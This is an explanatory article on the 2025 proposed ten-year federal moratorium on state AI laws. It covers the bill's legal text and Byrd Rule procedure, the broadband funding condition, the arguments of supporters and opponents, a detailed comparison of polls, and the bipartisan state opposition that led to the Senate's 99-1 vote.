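# Polling and Politics of the 2025 Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws

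## What would the moratorium have done, and who wanted it?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws about artificial intelligence. The ban soon became known as the AI moratorium, and its text changed several times in seven weeks. Senate Republicans rewrote it in June as a condition of federal broadband money, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. Despite the margin, it is hard to say whether public opinion had much influence on the Senate vote.

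Preemption is when federal law overrides or blocks state law on the same subject. Congress normally uses it to replace state rules with a national rule. That rule can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Nutrition labeling is an example of a ceiling, because Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change (Fu and Phillips-Robins, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, 2025).

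The bill went through Congress by budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, enough for a majority but short of 60. However, the Byrd Rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary effect out of reconciliation bills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six grounds for objection, two of which threatened the moratorium. A provision is out of order if it changes neither spending nor revenue and does not set the "terms and conditions" of either. It is also out of order if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy. A senator has to raise the objection. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and it takes 60 votes to keep a provision ruled out of order.

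### The House text

Section 43201 of the bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. The same section contained the moratorium. For ten years from enactment, no state, city or county could have enforced any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but nobody could have enforced them, and the ban also applied to existing laws.

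The definitions covered much more than chatbots. An automated decision system meant any computation, whether based on AI or on ordinary statistics and data analysis, whose score, classification or recommendation would "materially influence or replace human decision making". Much ordinary credit and insurance software fits that description. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and several cities among the laws at risk.

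The moratorium had two exceptions. First, a state could enforce any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the House added this exemption shortly before the floor vote. Second, a state could enforce a law whose primary purpose and effect was to clear the way for AI, for instance by speeding up permits. Such a law could place a substantive requirement on AI only if federal law imposed the same requirement or if it applied equally to other systems doing a comparable job, and any fee could not exceed reasonable costs.

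Lawyers disagreed about how much this protected. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide from the free-market R Street Institute, read the bill as exempting any law that treated AI and non-AI systems equally, so ordinary consumer protection, civil rights and privacy statutes would all have survived. The wording does not quite support that reading, because the word "and" joins the conditions and a law therefore had to meet every one. A general statute against deceptive practices does not have the promotion of AI as its primary purpose, though it might still have escaped on the ground that it does not "regulate" AI. Frazier and Thierer also pointed out that courts might resolve doubts in the states' favor, under a presumption that Congress does not displace state powers unless it clearly means to.

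The moratorium would fairly clearly have covered Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024. The act requires certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, and all other businesses to do so when a consumer asks. A business that staffs its chat window with people has no such duty, so the act does not qualify for the exception for equal treatment, however one reads the "and". Cantwell listed it among the laws that states could no longer enforce under the moratorium.

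The moratorium's effect on laws against sexual deepfakes is harder to determine. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that in 2024 alone, 22 states passed laws against using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery. Under the House text, prosecutors could still have brought charges under the criminal laws among these, but Cantwell concluded that the moratorium would block victims' civil suits for damages, though she allowed that her own state's statute might survive as content-neutral. She also thought the moratorium endangered a California law that requires social media platforms to provide a way to report such images and to take down those reported.

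The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, went further, warning that the provision would "sweep away numerous laws" against AI-generated pornography, including child pornography. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a page from the committee's Democratic side, includes the statement. The warning overstates the danger of the House text, which would not have affected criminal bans. But the Senate draft of June 5, which TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces in full, had no exception for criminal penalties, so the warning was more justified for that draft.

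The moratorium's effect on state privacy laws was uncertain. Seventeen states give residents a right to opt out of automated profiling, and Cantwell expected those clauses to become unenforceable while the rest of each statute stood. Amba Kak, codirector of the AI Now Institute, told The Markup (2025) that one could reasonably read the exceptions as sparing state privacy law, but that it was risky to count on courts agreeing. The law firm DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) noted that once the ten years ended, states might or might not be able to pursue violations from the period of the ban.

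The bill set no federal standard, either minimum or maximum, to replace the state laws it would have suspended. Fu and Phillips-Robins call this unusual because Congress has typically supplied a substantive federal rule when it preempted state law on a new technology. Frazier and Thierer cite counterexamples, including the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped discriminatory state taxes on online commerce without creating a federal tax regime. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is another precedent, and a good one, because it cut back federal and state regulation together. The Institute for Law & AI accepts this but notes that the airline law barred state rules on "rates, routes, or services", whereas the moratorium was closer to a ban on every state law regulating airplanes. This objection about scope seems the sounder one, since Congress had removed state rules without replacing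 them before, but rarely across a whole policy area.

### Through the House

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its part of the budget bill, including the moratorium, by 29 to 24 on May 14, Inside Global Tech reports. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, called the moratorium a "giveaway to big tech" and proposed an amendment to remove it, which the committee rejected before approving the bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that the moratorium satisfied the Byrd Rule because the section's purpose was to spend $500 million on federal computer systems and the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of doing so.

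On May 22 the full House passed the bill 215 to 214. Members voted on the entire package, which the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* describes as a tax and immigration measure. The vote is therefore poor evidence of how many members wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, or had given it much thought.

### The broadband condition

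Obernolte's argument was flawed because the Commerce Department could still buy the same software with the same $500 million if the Senate cut the moratorium. The Congressional Research Service describes a nearly identical test, under which a condition is arguably extraneous if removing it leaves spending unchanged. Even Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who liked the policy, told reporters that it might not get through Senate procedure, according to Fortune (2025).

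Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, published a different version on June 5. It moved the moratorium into the law governing the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal program to help states extend internet service. It also added $500 million to the program, allowed grants to pay for AI infrastructure, and cut off new BEAD money to any state that did not comply with a ten-year moratorium.

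Attaching conditions to grants is an established way to get policy past the Byrd Rule. Legislative Procedure's *What the Byrd Rule Actually Does* cites a 1990 reconciliation bill that changed the eligibility conditions for coastal management grants to pursue explicit policy goals. The moratorium could likewise pass as a condition on spending, because a state's eligibility for federal money would depend partly on whether it enforced its AI laws.

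The drafting did not match the theory at first. One clause of the June 5 text barred every "eligible entity", BEAD's term for the states, from enforcing AI laws. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that this bound all states whether or not they took any money, with an effect "nearly identical" to the House version. Later in June, Cruz's staff revised the text to call the moratorium a "temporary pause" and apply it only to states to which the government committed BEAD money after enactment. Axios (2025) reported that the parliamentarian accepted this draft because an official cost estimate now showed a small budgetary impact for individual parts of the section. A $25 million item for purchasing agreements also helped.

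The remaining dispute was over how much money a state could lose by continuing to enforce its AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* describes the fund as an "optional $500 million state AI program". Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, argued that all $42.45 billion was at stake and gave Utah as an example. The government had committed $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet passed any of it on to the companies that would build the networks. On her reading, Utah could not do so until it certified that it had stopped enforcing its AI laws, even if it requested none of the new money.

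In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the funding freeze covered only new money, but the clause that let the Commerce Department take back grants had no such limit. A state that accepted a small share of the $500 million and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its whole broadband grant. A companion memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), added that private companies could probably invoke the pause in court against a state. A right held by an outside company is hard to describe as a condition of a grant between the federal government and a state, which reopened the Byrd Rule question.

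The parliamentarian, who had already cleared the provision once, advised Cruz to rewrite it, according to a June 26 Bloomberg report cited in an update to *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (Center for American Progress, 2025). According to the update, the June 27 draft fixed nearly every problem the Center had found with the older broadband money. The parliamentarian then cleared the provision again, and Cruz said, "The issue is settled."

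The settlement weakened the policy somewhat. Split evenly among fifty states, the new $500 million would come to $10 million each, while Utah alone was due $317 million under the original program. If Cruz's account of the final draft was right, California and Colorado, the states that supporters of the moratorium complained about most, could have kept their AI laws by turning down the new money.

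### The supporters' case

Supporters argued that a developer sells much the same model everywhere, and so may have to satisfy every legislature at once. Frazier and Thierer wrote that American legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills related to AI in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. Their example was a pair of bills pending in New York and Illinois, each with its own reporting duties and regular outside audits. A company might be able to bear the costs of one such law, but the costs of several add up, and they weigh most on small companies. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, made the same point in committee, saying that a big firm can afford to navigate a patchwork of laws and a small one cannot.

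Business groups took up this theme in statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for startups, called state-by-state compliance "a complete barrier to entry". Statements also came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include the largest technology companies. Frazier and Thierer said venture capital firms backed preemption for the same reasons. They also named one prominent Democrat among the proponents, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed the most sweeping state AI law in the country and then had doubts about it.

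The number of bills is weaker evidence than it seems, because most bills die. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a tally for 2024 of 107 AI laws in 41 states, most of them narrow. Many created study bodies or research programs and regulated very little. Only Colorado had imposed extensive duties on developers, and Fu and Phillips-Robins judged the conflict between state laws that companies feared "plausible, but unrealized". They did agree with the moratorium's supporters that the market for building large models is national, and that the case for a single federal rule is strongest there.

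The Trump administration's argument for the moratorium was mostly about China. In posts quoted by the Center for American Progress, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws" and called it necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". The think tank noted that a single standard for fifty states is hard to reconcile with an optional fund. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, who directed the White House science and technology office, also supported the moratorium. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association of internet and network companies, described broadband and a national AI framework as inseparable parts of "winning America's AI race with China". Cruz instead compared state AI laws to European regulation. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* quotes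 talking points from the senator's committee about states "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation".

Supporters presented the moratorium as time for Congress to write a national standard, and they pointed to the general laws that would still apply. Few defended ten years without any rules. The Consumer Technology Association said the moratorium would give Congress "the space to establish a rational, unified national framework". Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute called it a compromise that put "getting regulation right over getting it fast". Obernolte hoped it would not have to last the full ten years.

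Neither chamber's text required Congress to pass a federal law, set a deadline for one, or ended the pause early if Congress failed to pass one. With state laws paused, the companies that opposed them would have had less reason to press for a federal law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was open to a federal standard but thought a moratorium without a plan for one would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

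## Did voters oppose it, and how much did the question matter?

Two polls asked voters about the moratorium itself before the Senate vote, and both found a majority against it. The polling firm Echelon Insights ran the first for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for children's online safety. Echelon surveyed 1,022 voters from May 20 to May 22, 2025, finishing on the day the House passed the bill. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) reports that 59% opposed a provision in the budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation* adds that 25% supported it. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%.

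YouGov ran the second poll on June 18 for the Institute for Family Studies, among 763 people who had voted in 2024. It asked whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating AI for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 36% of respondents "strongly" opposed and 7% "strongly" in favor. The institute's charts show that Trump voters opposed it by 44% to 23%, with a third unsure, and Harris voters by 65% to 14%. Opposition ranged from 70% among voters under 35 to 45% among those over 65.

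Both sponsors opposed the provision. Common Sense Media had led 77 organizations in urging Congress to reject it, and its chief executive, James Steyer, called the ban "reckless" in the announcement of the results. Scholars at the Institute for Family Studies had criticized the provision for failing to protect children. Each sponsor therefore had a motive to choose favorable questions and publish favorable answers, but that doesn't justify dismissing the results. The institute published its full question, which is short and contains no argument, although "block" has a negative connotation. Common Sense Media's announcement only paraphrases the question behind the 59%, so that figure is harder to check. Still, two different pollsters, about four weeks apart, found opponents ahead by 34 and 37 points.

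Neither question described the version that was before the Senate in late June. The institute acknowledged that the broadband condition now gave states a "choice", but YouGov asked about a ten-year block with no such condition. Judging by the published descriptions, neither question mentioned the federal standard that supporters hoped would follow. The institute also wrote that Americans were "unaware" of the provision when the House passed it. If that is right, many respondents first heard of the idea in the poll and knew little about it beyond the pollster's wording.

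In Echelon's poll, 81% also agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that, with the technology changing so quickly, it would be wrong to "force states to sit on the sidelines" for ten years. Only 11% disagreed. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* repeats the 81% figure, but that figure is weaker evidence than the 59%. The statement combines several claims, and a respondent who agrees that AI is risky may agree with the whole. The words "force" and "sidelines" also make the moratorium sound unreasonable, the statement gives no argument for it, and people tend to agree with agree-or-disagree items.

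Some respondents agreed with the statement, a slogan against the moratorium, but also supported the moratorium. Since 81% agreed with the statement and 25% supported the provision, at least 6% of the sample must have done both. Among Republicans, 78% agreed and 31% supported the provision, so at least 9% of them did both.

### One national policy or fifty

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, published a poll that seemed to show the opposite. Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters on June 3 and 4 for TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025). Asked which of two options they would prefer, "even if neither is exactly right", 71% chose "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and 29% chose "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence". When Morning Consult repeated the question at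 the end of the survey, the split was 76% to 24%.

Both were forced-choice questions with set alternatives and no "don't know" option. Just before the first one, Morning Consult asked whether a single national standard was important so that America could set standards for the world. The 22% of respondents who had no opinion on that then had to pick a side on the next question. The earlier question also made a case for national standards, and it came right after two questions about the AI race with China.

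Respondents saw nine other items between the first forced choice and the second, and most of these presented a case against state laws. Respondents read that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills, then said whether they thought this would hurt startups and whether it would help China. They also said whether they thought state and local officials knew enough to spot security vulnerabilities. The only real argument for the states was one sentence saying that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. Responses still shifted by only about four points between the two forced choices, based on the weighted counts behind the rounded percentages.

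The arguments in between therefore did not create TechNet's majority, and TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) suggests it was stable. Morning Consult repeated the survey among 1,978 registered voters from November 22 to 24, and the split was again 71% to 29% before the arguments and 75% to 25% after them. The alternatives offered seem to have mattered more. One policy sounds simpler than fifty mandates, and TechNet worded the question as if that one policy already existed. It did not ask about pausing state laws without a national policy, as the House bill proposed.

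A voter could consistently give both majority answers. Suppose their first choice is a national AI law, their second is state laws, and their last is no AI laws at all. TechNet asked voters to choose between the first two, so this voter would pick the national policy. The moratorium would have replaced the second with the last, at least until Congress acted, so they would oppose it. This was roughly Amodei's position. If the TechNet and Institute for Family Studies samples both represent the electorate reasonably well, at least 26% of voters must hold both views, because 71% and 55% add up to 126%.

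Voters could also want both levels of government to regulate AI, as 73% did in Echelon's poll. TechNet's forced-choice question did not offer that option, but 70% of respondents to its poll agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Many of those who chose a national policy may have had in mind minimum federal rules that states could add to, and the moratorium's supporters could not fairly count them as backing it.

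Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, asked about this distinction directly in an online poll of likely voters on November 24 and 25, 2025. In its *National AI Toplines* (2025), 53% wanted a minimum federal standard that states could add to, 34% wanted a single national standard that states could not exceed, and 13% were unsure. The 34% was about half the share that chose a national policy in TechNet's survey of the same week.

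Republicans in the Demand Progress poll preferred the ceiling by 46% to 38%, but not very firmly. On the next question, they favored letting states add their own rules by 44% to 40%, even though the question included some people's view that blocking state regulation made sense if a federal standard came with transparency requirements for major AI companies.

### Small changes in wording

The closest result came from the question with the least detail. On November 26, 2025, YouGov asked 14,928 adults whether they favored or opposed the federal government "blocking states from passing their own laws" on AI. The results page, YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), lists 14%, 20%, 17%, 19% and 30% without labeling the answers. YouGov (2026) repeated the question the following spring and labeled the answers, which ran from "strongly support"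 to "strongly oppose" and then "not sure". If the November figures follow the same order, 34% supported blocking state laws, 36% opposed it and 30% were unsure. If support and opposition were reversed, the gap would still be two points.

The Institute for Family Studies published *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) on November 21, when Republican leaders were considering a preemption provision for the annual defense bill. For this poll, YouGov had asked voters about a ban on state AI regulation that Congress would add "to a military spending bill", and 57% were opposed and 19% in favor. Opponents led by 38 points, compared with two points in YouGov's own question a few days later.

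Part of the difference could come from who answered, since the institute polled voters and YouGov polled all adults. The spring 2026 survey suggests this effect was small. Among all adults, 31% supported blocking state laws and 40% opposed it, close to the roughly 32% and 42% given by a simple average of Trump voters and Harris voters. The military bill is a more likely explanation, because people may dislike Congress attaching an unrelated measure to it, whatever they think of state AI laws.

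The phrase "for ten years" may have had a similar effect in the June 2025 poll. YouGov's one-line question set no end date, so read literally it described a longer ban than the moratorium, but it drew more support. Respondents probably reacted to how drastic the proposal sounded, and ten years sounds like a long time in AI.

Morning Consult's polls for two clients show a similar contrast. From December 17 to 19, a month after TechNet's second survey, the firm polled 1,800 registered voters for Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies. The question began by mentioning Trump's recent executive order against state AI laws. In Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57% said states should be able to pass AI laws "so they can address local needs and concerns". Another 24% said states should not, "so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations",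 and 18% were unsure. The wording presented state laws as serving residents and blocking them as serving companies. Respondents had already rated seven possible effects of AI, five of them bad, and considered whether a White House dinner gave technology executives undue influence. These earlier questions primed respondents much as TechNet's had, but in the opposite direction.

| Sponsor and pollster | Dates | Sample | Question, in brief | State side | Blocking or national side | Unsure |
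|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, Echelon | May 20–22, 2025 | 1,022 voters | Ten-year block in the budget bill | 59% | 25% | about 16% |
| TechNet, Morning Consult | June 3–4, 2025 | 2,065 registered voters | One national policy or 50 state policies | 29% | 71% | no such option |
| Institute for Family Studies, YouGov | June 18, 2025 | 763 voters | Congress blocking states for ten years | 55% | 18% | 27% |
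| Institute for Family Studies, YouGov | November 2025 | Voters | Block in a military spending bill | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| TechNet, Morning Consult | November 22–24, 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | One national policy or 50 state policies | 29% | 71% | no such option |
| Demand Progress | November 24–25, 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Whether states may make their own AI laws | 52% | 35% | 12% |
| YouGov | November 26, 2025 | 14,928 adults | Federal government blocking state AI laws | 36% (inferred) | 34% (inferred) | 30% |
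| Tech Oversight, Morning Consult | December 17–19, 2025 | 1,800 registered voters | Whether states may pass AI laws, with a reason for each side | 57% | 24% | 18% |
| YouGov | March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adults | Federal government blocking state AI laws | 40% | 31% | 30% |

In every poll that asked about stopping states from making AI laws, about a third of respondents or fewer supported the idea. Opposition varied much more, from 36% to 59%, largely because the number of undecided people varied. The polls are decent evidence that most voters opposed the moratorium as the House wrote it, but not that most Americans oppose preemption in general, because opponents fell short of a majority both times the question was asked with the barest wording.

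General polls about AI regulation are weak evidence of whether voters opposed the moratorium, because people can want strict rules and still want the federal government to set them. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey in which 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep AI safety and data security rules even if development slowed. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 77% of Republicans thought AI should be more regulated, but more Republicans supported blocking state laws than opposed it.

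### Party labels

That Republican result, 43% to 28% in favor of blocking state laws, reverses the earlier polls. In November, Trump voters opposed the idea by 43% to 25%, according to the Institute for Family Studies. That was a plurality, although the institute's highlights claimed "majorities across parties". By the spring, Trump voters supported it by 43% to 29%. Trump had signed the executive order in between, so some may have followed his lead. But YouGov's spring question also left out Congress and the military bill, and nobody can tell from these two polls which change mattered more.

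The Demand Progress poll looks at first like a better test because it asked about the issue both with and without party names. Early on, respondents read that a bill in Congress would prevent states from passing their own AI laws, with no mention of either party. Republicans said by 47% to 41% that states should be allowed to pass them. Later, respondents read that Republicans wanted to put the policy in the defense bill and that Democrats objected, along with each party's argument. This time, Republicans sided with their party by 44% to 32%.

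Democrats moved further in the other direction, from a 27-point lead for the states to a 49-point lead for their party's side. The overall lead barely changed, from 17 points to 18. One would expect this pattern if people took cues from their parties.

But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the second question changed several things at once. It was about whether a provision belonged in the defense bill rather than whether states should have AI laws. It also introduced new arguments. It described Republicans as believing that AI progress was essential to national security, and their side's answer included not blocking "a policy that could increase innovation and growth". Those arguments might have persuaded some Republicans even without the party labels. Fewer people answered the second question (1,842, compared with the full sample of 2,257). Between the two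 questions, Demand Progress had also asked Democrats, but not Republicans, a series of questions that linked the bill to Trump.

A cleaner test would give two random halves of a sample the same question, with party names in only one version. TechNet ran a similar test on a smaller point in its November survey. It asked about half the respondents whether it was wrong for "individual states" to be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and asked the others about "large states like California or Texas". The share who disagreed that it was wrong rose from 17% to 23% when the question named the two states. The effect is modest, but it is much easier to interpret than the Republican shift in the Demand Progress poll because the rest of the sentence stayed nearly the same.

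### Which government should lead

Most of these polls used online panels whose members had signed themselves up. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center used a probability-based panel, recruited by random selection, which gives a better basis for generalizing to the whole population. Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, it asked 1,330 adults whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. In the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to favor federal leadership (57% to 48%), even though the president was a Republican.

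This is good evidence that few Americans want states to be the main regulators of AI. It is much weaker evidence that they support preemption, because the federal government can take the lead without stopping states from acting. In the same survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, which does not suggest much support for removing rules before new ones exist.

Echelon's May 2025 poll had found almost the reverse. Asked whom they trusted more to "regulate AI appropriately", 53% of voters named state and local leaders and 15% named lawmakers in Washington. The two results are compatible if people think AI is a national problem but doubt that Congress will handle it well. Voters who think this have a good reason to keep state laws in force while they wait for a federal one.

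Even the preference for federal leadership depends partly on which answers a poll offers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted from December 12 to 15, 2025, that offered more choices. The technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. Combining Congress and the president gives the federal government only 35%. About one in ten voters wanted no regulation at all.

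## Why did officials of both parties oppose it, and how did the vote become 99 to 1?

State officials began organizing against the moratorium before the full House voted on it. On May 16, 2025, two days after the House committee approved the text, 40 attorneys general sent Congress a letter asking it to reject the moratorium. Republicans Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire led the letter with Democrats Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) lists signers from 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories.

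On June 3, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent Congress their own letter. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, coordinated the letter, so the nearly even split probably reflects how it recruited signers. The signers were a small share of the more than 7,000 state legislators nationwide, but the letter showed that opposition was not confined to a few states.

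On June 26, six associations of state and local governments, including NASCIO, which represents state chief information officers, also wrote to the leaders of both chambers. The next day, 17 Republican governors sent a letter to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors' effort.

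The governors' letter was probably the hardest for Republican senators to ignore. It called the budget bill "a win for the American people" and asked Congress to remove "one small portion of it", so a senator could agree with the governors and still support the president's main bill. The signers governed the home states of 32 of the 53 Republican senators, including Thune's South Dakota. Among Republican senators' home states, only Florida, Kentucky, Texas and West Virginia had neither a governor nor an attorney general who had signed one of the two letters.

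### What the states objected to

Many of the officials objected first to losing authority. The state legislators warned that the moratorium would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states", according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *State lawmakers oppose proposed 10 year freeze on AI laws regulations* (2025). Utah state senator Heidi Balderree called federal interference "a constitutional issue" at an online press conference described in Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

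This is weak as a legal claim, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and attach conditions to the money it grants. It is stronger as an argument about how long to restrict the states. Doug Fiefia, a Utah representative who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", and the attorneys general expected problems that nobody could yet foresee.

Officials also wanted to keep laws they had just passed. The governors cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and its protection of residents' likenesses, as well as Utah's disclosure law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared for a child-protection law that her legislature had just approved. She said in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that legislators could not act again for two years.

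The bipartisan letter from legislators raised concerns including deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and job displacement, according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back federal proposal limit AI regulation*. The governors did not mention discrimination or displacement. Officials of both parties agreed that states should keep the power to regulate AI, but they did not necessarily agree on how to use it.

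All four letters mentioned the lack of a federal replacement. The governors complained that states would have to wait for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. The legislators pointed to "the long absence of federal action to address privacy and social media harms", as quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

But opponents disagreed about what should happen if Congress wrote its own AI rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "room for a debate" on overriding a limited set of state laws as part of a federal framework. Paxton wanted federal law to cover national security and interstate commerce and leave the rest to the states. The six associations asked Congress to oppose any future attempt at preemption. A senator who voted against the moratorium on July 1 could still have supported a different preemption bill later.

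The threat to broadband money mattered most to the associations. They opposed tying any federal funds to the moratorium, and argued that the condition would punish rural and underserved places that needed the money for services such as telemedicine and distance learning. The governors did not mention broadband, and wrote as if the moratorium would bind every state. Their description was already out of date. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* reports that earlier that day the parliamentarian had limited the condition to the new $500 million. Senators still worried about broadband money after the ruling. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) gives two reasons for Republican opposition in the Senate, which were the risk to internet grants and the value senators placed on their own states' AI laws.

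### The five-year deal

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had reason to care about both children's safety and musicians. In 2024 her state had enacted the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Tennessee's attorney general had helped lead the first letter to Congress, and its governor, Bill Lee, had signed the last. Blackburn was also trying to pass a federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, which cites Politico, she made a deal with Ted Cruz partly because she thought it would make him more likely to advance that bill.

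They announced the deal on Sunday, June 29. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and still applied only to states that took some of the new money. Under the full text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), states could have kept enforcing "generally applicable" laws. The text's examples included laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. On this point the deal gave states more room than the House text, which had seemed to require that such laws also have the promotion of AI as their main purpose.

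But these laws had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Bullock and Arnold published an analysis late that evening arguing that the phrase undid the exemption. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so AI companies bear almost all of its burden, and a court could easily call that disproportionate.

The burden test could be read to apply only to the last item on the list, judge-made common law. Bullock and Arnold thought this unlikely, because a comma separates the test from the list as a whole and because common law is general and would rarely burden AI more than anything else. A court might still have hesitated to conclude that Congress had exempted a kind of law and then withdrawn the exemption in the same sentence. Even so, companies could probably have sued to stop enforcement, so Tennessee might have had to win a lawsuit before it could rely on its own act.

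By Monday a coalition of more than 130 organizations was making a similar argument. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, the coalition pointed out that many recent state laws burden AI systems "by design" because legislatures wrote them to address problems AI had created. It also warned that companies could use the new standard in pending court cases. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had released the language late at night without consulting the group. Transformer reports that advocacy groups passed Bullock and Arnold's analysis on to Senate leaders.

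### Bannon, Davis and Trump

Some conservatives also opposed the deal. At 8 a.m. on Monday, Mike Davis, a lawyer in Trump's circle who runs the conservative Article III Project, called Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast. Davis wanted to use the show's first hour to attack the moratorium, according to Nguyen's *The Unholy Alliance That Killed the AI Moratorium*. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes Davis urging Bannon's audience to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Perrigo and Chow's *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reports that Bannon said he also called Blackburn himself.

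Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from David Sacks, Howard Lutnick and Cruz. Trump did not publicly take a side before the vote, so Republican senators could vote to remove the moratorium without defying a public request from him. Cruz said on the Senate floor that the president had privately called the compromise "terrific", but that is only Cruz's account. When the Associated Press asked about Sacks after the vote, the White House replied that Trump was "fully supportive" of the bill the Senate had passed, which no longer contained the moratorium.

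On Monday night Blackburn withdrew from the deal. The Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart* quotes her statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

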